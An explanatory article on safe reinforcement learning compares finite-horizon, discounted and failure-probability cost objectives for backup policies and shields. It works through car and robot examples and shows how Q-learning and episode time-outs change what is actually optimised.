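# Discounted and finite-horizon objectives in safe reinforcement learning

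## Background: costs, horizons and backup policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program observes its situation and picks an action. This leads to a new situation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the task is going. Safe reinforcement learning deals with systems, such as robots and vehicles, that can do damage during or after training. One common design trains two decision rules, or policies. The task policy pursues the reward, while the backup policy only has to prevent damage and takes over when the task policy is about to cause it.

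To train a backup policy, an engineer has to express "keep out of trouble" as a formula. The usual formula assigns a cost to each bad event and adds up the costs over time. The sum can stop after a fixed number of steps, or it can run forever with later costs counting for less. The engineer can instead measure the probability that anything bad ever happens. Which of two policies counts as safer can depend on which of these measures the engineer chooses.

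### A car that has to brake

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy, written π, specifies an action for each state, or a probability for each action in that state.

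*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the safety problem with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One can still slow down in time, but the other is so fast and so close that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once.

If we divide the road into cells, the state consists of the car's distance to an obstacle ahead, in cells, and its speed, in cells per step. At each step the policy brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The car crashes if its distance to the obstacle falls to zero or below. From a distance of 4 at speed 3, the car can brake in time. It moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops with a cell to spare. From a distance of 3 at the same speed, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and crashes even though it brakes at every step.

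Thomas and colleagues call a state like that irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if a violation must come within k steps whatever the controller does. The car at distance 3 and speed 3 is 2-irrecoverable.

The cost at step t, written c(t), is 1 if the action at that step crashes the car and 0 otherwise. Steps start at 0.

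The value function V(s) is the expected total cost from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Most definitions multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a crash counts as 1 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1 and about 0.35 at step 10.

For the car at distance 4 and speed 3, the Q-values under the best possible driving afterwards take a minute to work out:

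- Braking costs 0.
- Accelerating raises the speed to 4 and crashes the car at step 0, for a cost of 1.
- Coasting leaves the car one cell from the obstacle at speed 3, where all three actions crash it at step 1. The cost is γ, or 0.9.

A Q-function is useful for safety because it accounts for what happens after the current step. Coasting has a high Q-value even though nothing bad happens on the step itself.

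### Task policy, backup policy and shield

Reinforcement learning took the idea of a backup controller from control engineering. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when a safety condition is at risk. Control engineers have their own terms for such systems. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a nominal policy and a backup policy joined by a "safety filter". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "runtime assurance", which requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm.

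In reinforcement learning, the component that does the switching is usually called a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields from a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. These shields work with any learning algorithm because they depend only on its inputs and outputs, but someone has to supply the model. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, removed this requirement by using data to learn which situations are dangerous.

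Their system has three learned parts. The task policy maximises reward. The backup policy, which they call the recovery policy, is trained only to avoid violations. The safety critic is a Q-function for cost that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, given a state and a proposed action. At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the shield compares the critic's estimate with a risk threshold ε. If the estimate is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the task policy proposes to coast when the agent is four cells from the obstacle at speed 3. An accurate critic gives 0.9, so the shield rejects the action and the backup policy brakes.

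A critic forecasts cost under a particular policy, and the choice of policy can affect when the shield intervenes. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the behaviour of the task policy, shield and backup policy acting together. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) evaluate the backup policy alone, so the shield checks at each step whether the backup policy could still recover after the proposed action. They argue that training on the combined system can class recoverable actions as dangerous and cause needless interventions. A shield can also work without a learned critic. In model predictive shielding, which *Towards Safe World Models* describes, the shield checks whether the proposed action leaves a feasible trajectory for the backup policy.

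The main alternative is to use a single policy for both reward and safety. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a budget to an MDP, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum. Thananjeyan and colleagues also start from a CMDP, with costs of 0 or 1 only, but they use two policies because exploring for reward and avoiding violations often conflict. Goodall and Belardinelli object to the budget because it limits only the average cost. A budget of 1 per run allows a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on every run, but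 also one that incurs no cost on 99 runs and a cost of 100 on the hundredth.

### Four objectives

In all these systems, "cost" can mean any of four quantities. In the table, E[…] is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment, and H is a whole number of steps. Each quantity also depends on the policy and the starting state, which the symbols don't show.

| Objective | Symbol | Definition |
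|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon cost | F(H) | E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(H−1)] |
| Discounted cost | D(γ) | E[c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + …], without end, γ below 1 |
| Truncated discounted cost | D(γ, H) | E[c(0) + γ c(1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ c(H−1)] |
| Probability of ever failing | P | Pr[the system reaches an unsafe state at any future time] |

Steps are counted from 0, so a horizon of H covers steps 0 to H−1. Papers differ on these details. Wachi and colleagues use the truncated discounted cost as their general form, but their sum includes step H and so has one more term. Thananjeyan and colleagues assign the cost to the unsafe state rather than to the action that leads into it, so every crash is counted one step later. Under the discounted cost, this delay multiplies the cost of every crash by γ and doesn't change any ranking. Under the finite-horizon cost, it can remove a crash on the last step from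 the sum.

It also matters whether a cost can recur. A car that scrapes along a barrier may pay 1 on each of twenty steps, and its finite-horizon cost is a count of scrapes. A crash that ends the episode (a single run from start to finish) happens once or not at all. Let T be the step on which the crash happens, with T infinite if there is no crash. Then c(t) is 1 at t = T and 0 at every other step, so the sum c(0) + … + c(H−1) is 1 if T is at most H−1 and 0 if it is not. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Therefore

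F(H) = Pr[T ≤ H−1],

and as H grows without limit this becomes the probability that T is finite, which is P. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out the same thing about their critic: because their episodes end on a violation, a discount factor of 1 would turn its target into the plain probability of a future violation.

If the car can crash only once, at step T, and γ is below 1, then D(γ) = E[γᵀ], where γᵀ counts as 0 when T is infinite. A late crash therefore weighs less than an early one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step. D(γ) is then the probability that the car crashes before this random ending. At γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, the ending comes after about two seconds on average.

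When a cost can recur within a run, the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state may be less than the expected number of visits, but never more. Wachi and colleagues cite this bound as a way to replace a difficult probability constraint with an easier one on a sum. The two quantities can differ widely. If one run in ten ends with the car scraping the barrier for twenty steps, and the other nine are clean, the expected number of visits is 2 and the probability of at least one is 0.1.

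### Q-learning and bootstrapping

The Q-values for the car came from reasoning about a road whose rules were known. Q-learning finds such values from experience. After each step the algorithm has the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s′, and it adjusts one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [c + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The minimum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. If the step ended the episode in a crash, the term with the minimum drops out because no further cost can follow. Murphy gives the rule for rewards, so his version has a maximum instead of a minimum. He also states that the entries in a table converge to the Q-values of the best policy if every state-action pair is visited infinitely often and the learning rate decays suitably.

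The table entry moves towards the target c + γ min Q(s′, a′), where c is the observed cost and the second term is the table's current estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation instead waits until each episode ends and averages the observed total costs.

Bootstrapping passes information about a crash back one step at a time. In this example, the car's table starts at zero, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The car coasts from distance 4 at speed 3 and incurs no cost. The next state's entries are all 0, so the entry for coasting stays at 0. Now one cell from the obstacle, the car brakes and crashes, and the entry for braking in that state becomes 1. The entries for coasting and accelerating there are still 0, so the minimum is still 0. It rises to 1 only after the car has crashed with all three actions. The next time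 the car coasts from distance 4 at speed 3, the update gives the correct value, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, before the car crashes on that run.

Safety critics such as the one in *Recovery RL* work the same way, but they use a neural network instead of a table and the current policy's next action instead of the minimum. Neither version includes H in its update or takes the time remaining as an input, so Q-learning fits only some of the four objectives.

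### Why discounts, and why horizons

Discounting is the default in reinforcement learning largely because it makes the mathematics easier. An undiscounted sum over infinitely many steps can be infinite. If two policies both scrape the barrier for ever, one twice as often as the other, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to tell the policies apart. With γ below 1, a cost of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

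Discounting also makes the update a contraction. If the algorithm knows the environment's probabilities and replaces every entry in the table with its exact target at once, the largest error in the table shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same table from any starting guess. At γ = 0.99, 459 such sweeps are enough to bring the error below one per cent of its initial size. At γ = 1, this argument no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

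Finally, a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary optimal policy, meaning one whose choice depends on the current state and not on the time step. An agent can act optimally by looking up the current state and taking the action with the lowest entry. A problem with a finite sum does not always have such a policy, because the cost of an action can depend on how many steps remain. At distance 4 and speed 3, coasting and braking both cost 0 if one step remains, since the crash falls outside the sum. With two steps remaining, coasting costs 1.

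Finite horizons come from how people run experiments and use machines. Training episodes end, and Wachi and colleagues include a fixed episode length H in their definition of a CMDP. Engineers also think in terms of missions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, for example, evaluates a high-level command by whether the vehicle can still complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

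The consequences of an unsafe choice also often appear within a limited time. Thomas and colleagues observe that a driver never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop, which is three steps for the car at speed 3. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that fails to surface and must run out of oxygen within a finite time. Both teams assume that an unsafe choice becomes apparent within some horizon H*. Thomas and colleagues have another reason to keep the look-ahead short, because they predict the future with a learned model whose errors compound with every step. In their experiments, they look 10 steps ahead.

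A single system often contains several of these objectives. Thomas and colleagues predict 10 steps ahead and then train on an infinite discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic by an infinite discounted sum, but their algorithm takes a task horizon H as an input. In *RECREG*, the constraint is a probability over unlimited time, the model-free version of the shield checks a probability over H* steps, and the task policy maximises a discounted reward. These objectives can disagree, so it matters which one the backup policy minimises.

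## What each objective prefers: worked calculations

Suppose a delivery robot has rolled onto a closed road that ends in a drop, and its backup policy has taken over with only two actions available. With action A, the robot swerves onto the kerb, where it tips over immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise stands safely forever. With action B, it keeps rolling and is certain to go over the edge at step 60. Either accident incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run.

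A's accident can only happen at step 0, which every sum includes at full weight, so A's cost is 0.05 under every objective. B's cost is 0 if the sum stops before step 60. Otherwise, it is γ⁶⁰ with discounting and 1 without.

| Objective | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.046 | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.547 | A |
| Truncated discounted, γ = 0.95, H = 50 | 0.05 | 0 | B |
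| Truncated discounted, γ = 0.99, H = 50 | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Truncated discounted, γ = 0.95, H = 100 | 0.05 | 0.046 | B |
| Truncated discounted, γ = 0.99, H = 100 | 0.05 | 0.547 | A |
| Finite-horizon, H = 50 | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Finite-horizon, H = 100 | 0.05 | 1 | A |
| Probability of ever failing | 0.05 | 1 | A |

Five of the nine rows favour B, the action that destroys the robot every time. B is the right choice if a crew is sure to collect the robot at step 50, because B is then harmless and swerving is a pointless risk. But engineers often pick γ = 0.95 because training is stable with it, and H = 50 because the simulator's episodes are that long, without having decided that a crew is coming.

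### Cheap harm and free harm

Discounting gives less weight to later harm. A discounted objective penalizes a certain failure at step t as much as an immediate failure with probability γᵗ. This weight halves about every 14 steps at γ = 0.95 and about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an "ε-effective horizon" as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. For ordinary discounting it is log ε / log γ, rounded up. If ε is set to A's risk of 0.05, the effective horizon is 59 steps at γ = 0.95 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99. After discounting, a certain failure at that step or later counts for less than A's risk. Discounting at γ = 0.95 therefore favours B, by a margin of two steps. The two actions tie at about γ = 0.951. If the drop were 300 steps away, γ = 0.99 would also favour B.

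Still, discounting never reduces the cost of a later failure to zero. If swerving carried no risk, A would have zero cost and B a positive cost, so discounting would favour A at any γ. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies that have to reach a safe region. If nothing is random, the discounted value is positive exactly when the policy reaches that region. Discounting therefore goes wrong when a policy has to weigh a risk now against a harm later. The differences in discounted cost can also become too small for a learned critic to pick up. At γ = 0.95, a failure that is certain to happen 200 steps from now has a discounted cost of 0.000035, which is probably well below the error of a neural network.

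*Planning or Learning* (2026) describes what looks like a practical case in machine maintenance scheduling, where maintenance costs money now and prevents bearing failures much later. The study trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table), and the resulting policies tended to skip maintenance and let bearings fail. Raising γ to 0.999 barely changed the behaviour. The paper attributes this to failures lying far beyond the effective horizon, but calls the explanation a plausible heuristic and doesn't prove it.

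Discounting can also give an endless harm a lower total cost than a short one, because a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to only 1/(1−γ). *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which one policy cycles forever at a cost of 1 per step, while another incurs costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps and then reaches its goal. At γ = 0.9 the cycle costs 10 and the route to the goal costs 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.95 the costs are 20 and 13.1, so the optimal policy goes to the goal.

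Truncation leaves out any harm that occurs at step H or later. With H = 60, the sum covers steps 0 to 59, so B's cost is 0, whereas with H = 61 and no discounting it is 1. If A carried no risk, both actions would have a cost of 0 at H = 60, and the objective would not favor the safe one. Raising γ doesn't help, because γ only changes the weights of terms that are in the sum.

In an example from *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026), a greedy action earns 1 on each of the H + 1 steps that the truncated sum includes, but taking it even once leads to a penalty of M just after the sum stops. A patient action earns nothing and avoids the penalty. The truncated sum always favours the greedy action because it leaves out the penalty. With H = 50 and M = 1,000, the greedy policy has a truncated sum of 51 but a total of −949 once the penalty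 is included. Because M can be any size, there is no upper limit on the loss.

Fixing one of these errors does not fix the other. In the table, extending the horizon from 50 to 100 corrects the choice at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.95 the longer sum includes the fall and discounts it so much that it still counts for less than A. Some systems use both a finite horizon and discounting. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts whether the system will stay safe over the next H steps, and its training data gives less weight to later violations within those steps.

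### How much a truncated sum can miss

When every cost lies between 0 and 1, there is a limit to how far truncation can change a discounted sum. The dropped tail is smallest if no costs occur from step H onwards, and largest if every one of those steps costs 1:

0 ≤ tail ≤ γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1−γ)

The proofs in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) use the same interval.

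To bound the lost performance, let π be the best policy for the truncated sum and π* the best policy for the full discounted sum.

1. The full cost of π is at most its truncated cost plus γᴴ/(1−γ), because its tail can't be larger than that.
2. The truncated cost of π is at most the truncated cost of π*, because π is the best policy for the truncated sum.
3. The truncated cost of π* is at most its full cost, because the dropped terms are never negative.

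Therefore the full cost of π exceeds that of π* by at most γᴴ/(1−γ). *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) gives the more general bound Lγᴴ/(1−γ) for a loss with any upper limit L, and notes that the bound is tight in the worst case.

A failure that ends the run can add to the total cost only once, so the tail is at most γᴴ, the discounted cost of a failure that is certain to happen at step H. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) bounds the tail in both cases by γᴴ times the largest discounted total that any run can produce. That total is 1/(1−γ) for recurring costs and 1 for a single failure.

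At γ = 0.99 these bounds shrink slowly. With H = 100, the bound is 36.6 for recurring costs, out of a possible total of 100, and 0.366 for a single failure. The recurring-cost bound first falls below 0.01 at H = 917, and the single-failure bound at H = 459. Cutting the sum at 100 steps when training with γ = 0.99 therefore changes the objective by an amount that could matter a great deal.

Whether it matters depends on when the costs fall. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* is about an AI system that chooses which tests to show a person who learns from seeing them. In its experiments with a discount factor of 0.99, planning only the first 120 steps kept at least 99% of the optimal performance, although the bound at 120 steps still allows an extra loss of about 30 times L. The bound is looser because it has to cover any continuation, however bad, while the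 planner continued sensibly by repeating its last choice.

The robot is closer to the worst case, because all of B's harm comes soon after the cutoff. With γ = 0.99 and H = 50, B scores better than A on the truncated sum but 0.497 worse on the full discounted sum. The loss would equal the bound of 0.605 if the drop came earlier, at step 50, and A carried no risk.

A small truncation bound also doesn't mean that the preferred policy is safe. At γ = 0.95 and H = 100, the bound for a single failure is 0.006, so truncation barely changes the discounted objective. But that objective favours B at this γ, and B always ends in a fall. The bound limits only the difference between the truncated and full discounted sums, and neither sum has to be close to the probability of ever failing. The undiscounted sum has no useful bound of this kind, since a policy that is certain to fail can have a finite-horizon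 cost of 0 if it fails after the horizon.

### Discounting as a random end

Murphy's reading of 1−γ as the chance that the mission ends after each step, whatever the robot has done, gives these numbers a concrete meaning. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so without any discounting the expected cost of this mission is the sum over t of

Pr[step t takes place] × E[c(t)] = γᵗ E[c(t)],

which is the discounted cost. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove the equivalence and trace it back to Derman's work of 1970.

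B's cost of 0.547 at γ = 0.99 is therefore the probability that the mission is still running at step 60. At γ = 0.95 that probability is only 0.046, slightly less than the risk of tipping over on the kerb, so the robot has a lower expected cost if it keeps rolling.

At γ = 0.99 the mission lasts 100 steps on average, but this differs from a fixed horizon of 100 because the length varies widely. Half of missions end within 69 steps, about 37% last beyond 100, and about 5% last beyond 300. The two objectives can rank actions in opposite orders, and either can be the more cautious. If the drop is at step 150, the fixed horizon gives B a cost of 0 and favours it, while γ = 0.99 gives B a cost of 0.221 and favours A. If the drop is back at step 60 and A's risk is raised to 0.6, the fixed horizon favours A because B is certain to fail within 100 steps, while γ = 0.99 favours B because its cost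 is 0.547, against 0.6 for A.

Both objectives are special cases of a more general formula. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that a mission of uncertain length is equivalent to an endless one in which each step's weight is the probability that the original mission reaches that step. A fixed horizon has weights of 1 through the last step and 0 afterwards. The weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on only if the mission has the same chance of ending at every step. The following table gives the cost of a failure that is certain to happen at each of three steps, for missions that last 100 steps on average.

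| Length of the mission | Failure at step 60 | Failure at step 150 | Failure at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends after each step with probability 0.01 | 0.547 | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| Any length from 1 to 199, all equally likely | 0.698 | 0.246 | 0 |

### When a random end is the right question

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, apply the same idea directly to safety. They study agents that train on many tasks so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. Their starting point is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. This probability satisfies a recursive equation, but the corresponding update is generally not a contraction, so they define a discounted version:

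(1−γ) × E[g(0) + γ g(0)g(1) + γ² g(0)g(1)g(2) + …]

Here g(t) is 1 if the state at step t is safe and 0 if it isn't. They then prove that this value is exactly the probability that the agent stays safe until the mission ends at a random step. Let N be the last step of the mission, which equals t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, and let T be the step of the first failure. The product g(0)…g(t) is 1 if the agent has been safe through step t, meaning T > t, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the probability that the mission ends at step t times the probability that the agent is safe through step t, added over all t, which equals Pr[T > N].

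For a single failure, this is 1 minus the discounted cost, so it produces the same rankings. At γ = 0.95, the robot's chance of staying safe until the end is 0.950 with A and 0.954 with B. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.950 with A and 0.453 with B. Li and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed policy, the value approaches the probability of never failing as γ approaches 1. For the robot, that probability is 0.95 with A and 0 with B.

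It makes sense to maximise the probability of staying safe until a random end when the mission does end at random. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, gives the example of a robot that can break down at any time. A recall by an operator would also fit, if its timing doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. The mean length of the mission then determines γ. If recalls come once an hour on average and the robot takes ten steps a second, the mean length is 36,000 steps and γ should be about 0.99997. Setting γ to 0.99 would correspond to a mean length of only ten seconds.

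The interpretation fails if the robot's behaviour affects when the mission ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. A robot that drains its battery by driving fast ends its mission sooner, as does one that alarms its operator into pressing the stop button. The interpretation also fails if the mission's length is known. On a 100-step delivery, falling off the edge is as bad at step 60 as at step 0, and the finite-horizon cost with H = 100 weights both equally.

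A run that stops at step 30 counts as safe under this objective, even if the robot was rolling towards the drop at the time. That is reasonable if someone then picks the robot up, but not if another controller takes over from whatever position the backup policy has left it in.

In many systems the random end is only a by-product of the mathematics. Li and colleagues discount to obtain a contraction, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does the same but also interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), which studies controllers that must reach a target before hitting a forbidden region, points out that choosing the factor freely is risky, because a small one makes the random deadline early and may leave the controller little chance of reaching the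 target in time. A shield that compares a discounted value with a risk threshold checks only for failure before the random end, which may be a much weaker test than its designer intended.

### Rewarding safety instead of charging for failure

Discounting a penalty for failure favors policies that postpone failure, while discounting a reward for reaching safety favors policies that get there sooner. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without randomness, the best policy for a discounted safe-arrival reward is the one that arrives in the fewest steps.

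Favoring faster routes is harmless when every route is equally safe, but when routes differ in risk, discounting can favor a faster route over a safer one. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show that if an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, the discounted return is the average over all runs of γᵀ for each success and 0 for each failure, where T is now the step at which the episode stops. Suppose a robot can reach a safe bay in 5 steps with probability 0.8, or in 20 steps with certainty. At γ = 0.95, the fast route has a discounted return of 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.619, while the certain route has a return of only 0.358.

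This distortion disappears if the reward comes at a fixed time. Adalat and colleagues prove that when every episode has the same length H and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's success probability by the same γᴴ and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the robot on the closed road earns 1 for being intact after 100 steps and nothing otherwise. A is then worth 0.95γ¹⁰⁰ and B is worth 0, so A ranks higher at every γ. The practical drawback is that the values become small, with A worth only about 0.006 at γ = 0.95.

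When episodes can stop early, the discounted return falls short of the success probability by at most ξ if no episode lasts longer than H steps and γ is at least (1−ξ)^(1/H). For episodes of up to 100 steps, a γ of about 0.9999 keeps the error within 0.01. Setting γ to 1 removes the error, and the return stays finite because every episode ends.

### Time preference and attitude to risk

Discounting and a random end are equivalent only on average, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues note. At γ = 0.99, B's discounted cost is 0.547 on every run. With a random end and no discounting, B's cost is 1 on about 55% of runs and 0 on the others. The averages agree, but an engineer who cares about the worst runs would see a cost of 0.547 with discounting and 1 with a random end.

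*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) treats time preference and risk attitude as separate choices. It compares ordinary discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same γ at every step, with hyperbolic discounting, which gives step t a weight of 1/(1 + kt). A larger k makes the hyperbolic weight fall faster. With k = 1, the weight halves between steps 0 and 1 but falls by only about 9% between steps 9 and 10.

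In one example, an agent on a grid chooses one of six targets with different delays, payoffs and uncertainty. Combining exponential discounting (γ = 0.8) or hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) with three attitudes to risk gives six objectives, each with a different best target. The effect of the discount curve depends on the attitude to risk. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the agent that maximises the average payoff choose an earlier target, but makes both risk-averse agents choose a later one. Hyperbolic discounting gives less weight than exponential discounting to payoffs in the near future and more weight to distant ones, so which curve is more far-sighted depends on the delay.

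Hyperbolic weights can also make an agent reverse its choice as time passes. With k = 1, B's fall at step 60 has a discounted cost of 1/61, or 0.016, which is less than A's 0.05, so the robot chooses B. When the robot is still three steps from the closed road, A's risk has a discounted cost of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and B's fall has one of 1/64 = 0.0156, so the robot plans to swerve. Three steps later it arrives, the weights start again from step 0, and it rolls on. Ordinary discounting multiplies both costs by γ³ for the delay, so their order stays the same.

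To stick to the original plan, the policy has to know how much time has passed since the start. Moghimi and colleagues compared agents that kept the weights set at the start with agents that restarted the weights at every step, using hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. The agents that kept the original weights did better on 39 of the games, with a median improvement of 18% over three training runs per game. A policy with a finite-horizon cost also has to know the elapsed time, as the braking car did. With H = 100, the robot should swerve if it meets the closed road at step 0 but roll on if it meets it at step 50, because the fall would then come at step 110, after the sum has ended.

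## What Q-learning optimises when the written objective is a finite sum

To minimise the finite-horizon cost, an algorithm needs a policy whose choice at the closed road can depend on when the robot arrives. Ordinary Q-learning can't learn such a policy because its table has only one entry for each state and action, regardless of the time. It also solves a different problem, which is to minimise the discounted cost over an infinite horizon. Readers can easily miss this mismatch when a paper's objective is a sum up to H but its update rule doesn't contain H.

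In the example, the robot chooses only once, at the entrance to the road. If it rolls on, it cannot swerve later.

### Two recursions

Let Qₕ(s, a) be the lowest expected cost over the next h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. These tables follow from one another:

Q₀(s, a) = 0

Qₕ(s, a) = E[c + min Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′)] for h = 1, 2, …, H

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this recursion for rewards, working back from a value of zero after the last step. *Finite Horizon Q-Learning* (VP and Bhatnagar, 2021) gives it for costs and proves by induction that it finds the optimum. With no steps left there is no cost, so Q₀ is correct. If Qₕ₋₁ is correct, the best the agent can do after its first step is the lowest entry of Qₕ₋₁ in the new state. Adding the cost of the first step gives Qₕ.

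At the entrance to the road, swerving costs 0.05 in every table from Q₁ onwards. Rolling on costs 0 in Q₁ to Q₆₀ and 1 from Q₆₁ onwards. The robot uses the table for the number of steps left, so on a 100-step mission it swerves if it arrives by step 39 and otherwise rolls on.

Standard Q-learning looks for a single table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[c + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

The same table appears on both sides, so the solution is a fixed point, a table that the update leaves unchanged. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) explains that this is the equation for the infinite discounted problem. It has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and Q-learning is a way of solving it from data. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning in the same way, as a noisy version of repeatedly applying the right-hand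 side.

For the robot, the last cell before the drop has a cost of 1, the cell before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the entrance, where rolling on has a cost of γ⁶⁰. This is the discounted cost in the earlier table, 0.547 at γ = 0.99 and 0.046 at γ = 0.95. If the written objective is the finite-horizon cost with H = 100 and the engineer trains with γ = 0.95, the robot learns to roll on at every arrival time, although swerving at step 0 is better under that objective.

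A better choice of γ corrects the decision at step 0 but not the one at step 50. Suppose the robot arrives at step 0 on half of its missions and at step 50 on the other half. The average cost is 0.025 for a policy that uses the time step, 0.05 for always swerving and 0.5 for always rolling on. The best deterministic policy that doesn't use the time step therefore has twice the average cost of the one that does.

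According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field relies on stationary policies partly because infinite-horizon discounted problems have an optimal one. VP and Bhatnagar write that a stationary policy is rarely optimal with a finite horizon. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) overstate the point when they write that the best finite-horizon policy always depends on time, since a robot that only ever arrives at step 0 loses nothing by always swerving. But they are right that a stationary policy can be far from optimal. They also warn, citing earlier work, that algorithms built for the discounted problem can fail to meet the constraints of a finite episode.

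The standard recursion also produces the finite-horizon tables if we start from a table of zeros, set γ to 1 and replace every entry with its exact target at once. After h sweeps, the table is Qₕ. The finite-horizon method stops after H sweeps and keeps every table, while the standard method overwrites each table with the next and continues until nothing changes. Stopping Q-learning early doesn't recover the finite sum, because Q-learning changes one entry at a time, so at any moment some entries may reflect costs 40 steps ahead while others reflect none. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) also treats the two cases differently in its theory, relying on the contraction of a single unchanging operator for the infinite horizon and on an evolution backwards in time for the finite horizon.

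Q-learning's update is designed to optimise the discounted cost, but the algorithm doesn't always succeed. The standard convergence proof assumes finitely many states. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the instability of local learning algorithms* that Q-learning can fail in systems of two queues with no limit on their length, even when one of the two available actions would keep the queues stable.

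### Treating a time-out as a real ending

Training episodes usually stop after some number of steps T, so H could still affect learning through the time-out. The effect depends on how the code handles the last step. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) analyse the two options in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

The first option is to treat the time-out like a crash and drop the bootstrap term, so that the target on the last step is just c. A learner with one table then gets two kinds of target for the same entry. Let q(s, a) be the fraction of visits to that state and action that fall on the last step of an episode. If the learning rate decays suitably, the entry settles at the average of its targets:

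Q(s, a) = q E[c] + (1−q) E[c + γ min Q(s′, a′)] = E[c] + γ(1−q) E[min Q(s′, a′)]

The time-out therefore acts as an extra discount factor of 1−q. If visits to every state are spread evenly over the T steps of an episode, q is 1/T in every state and the extra factor is 1−1/T. With T = 100 that is 0.99, even if γ is 1. Pardo and colleagues work out the case T = 3, where the learner bootstraps on two thirds of its updates.

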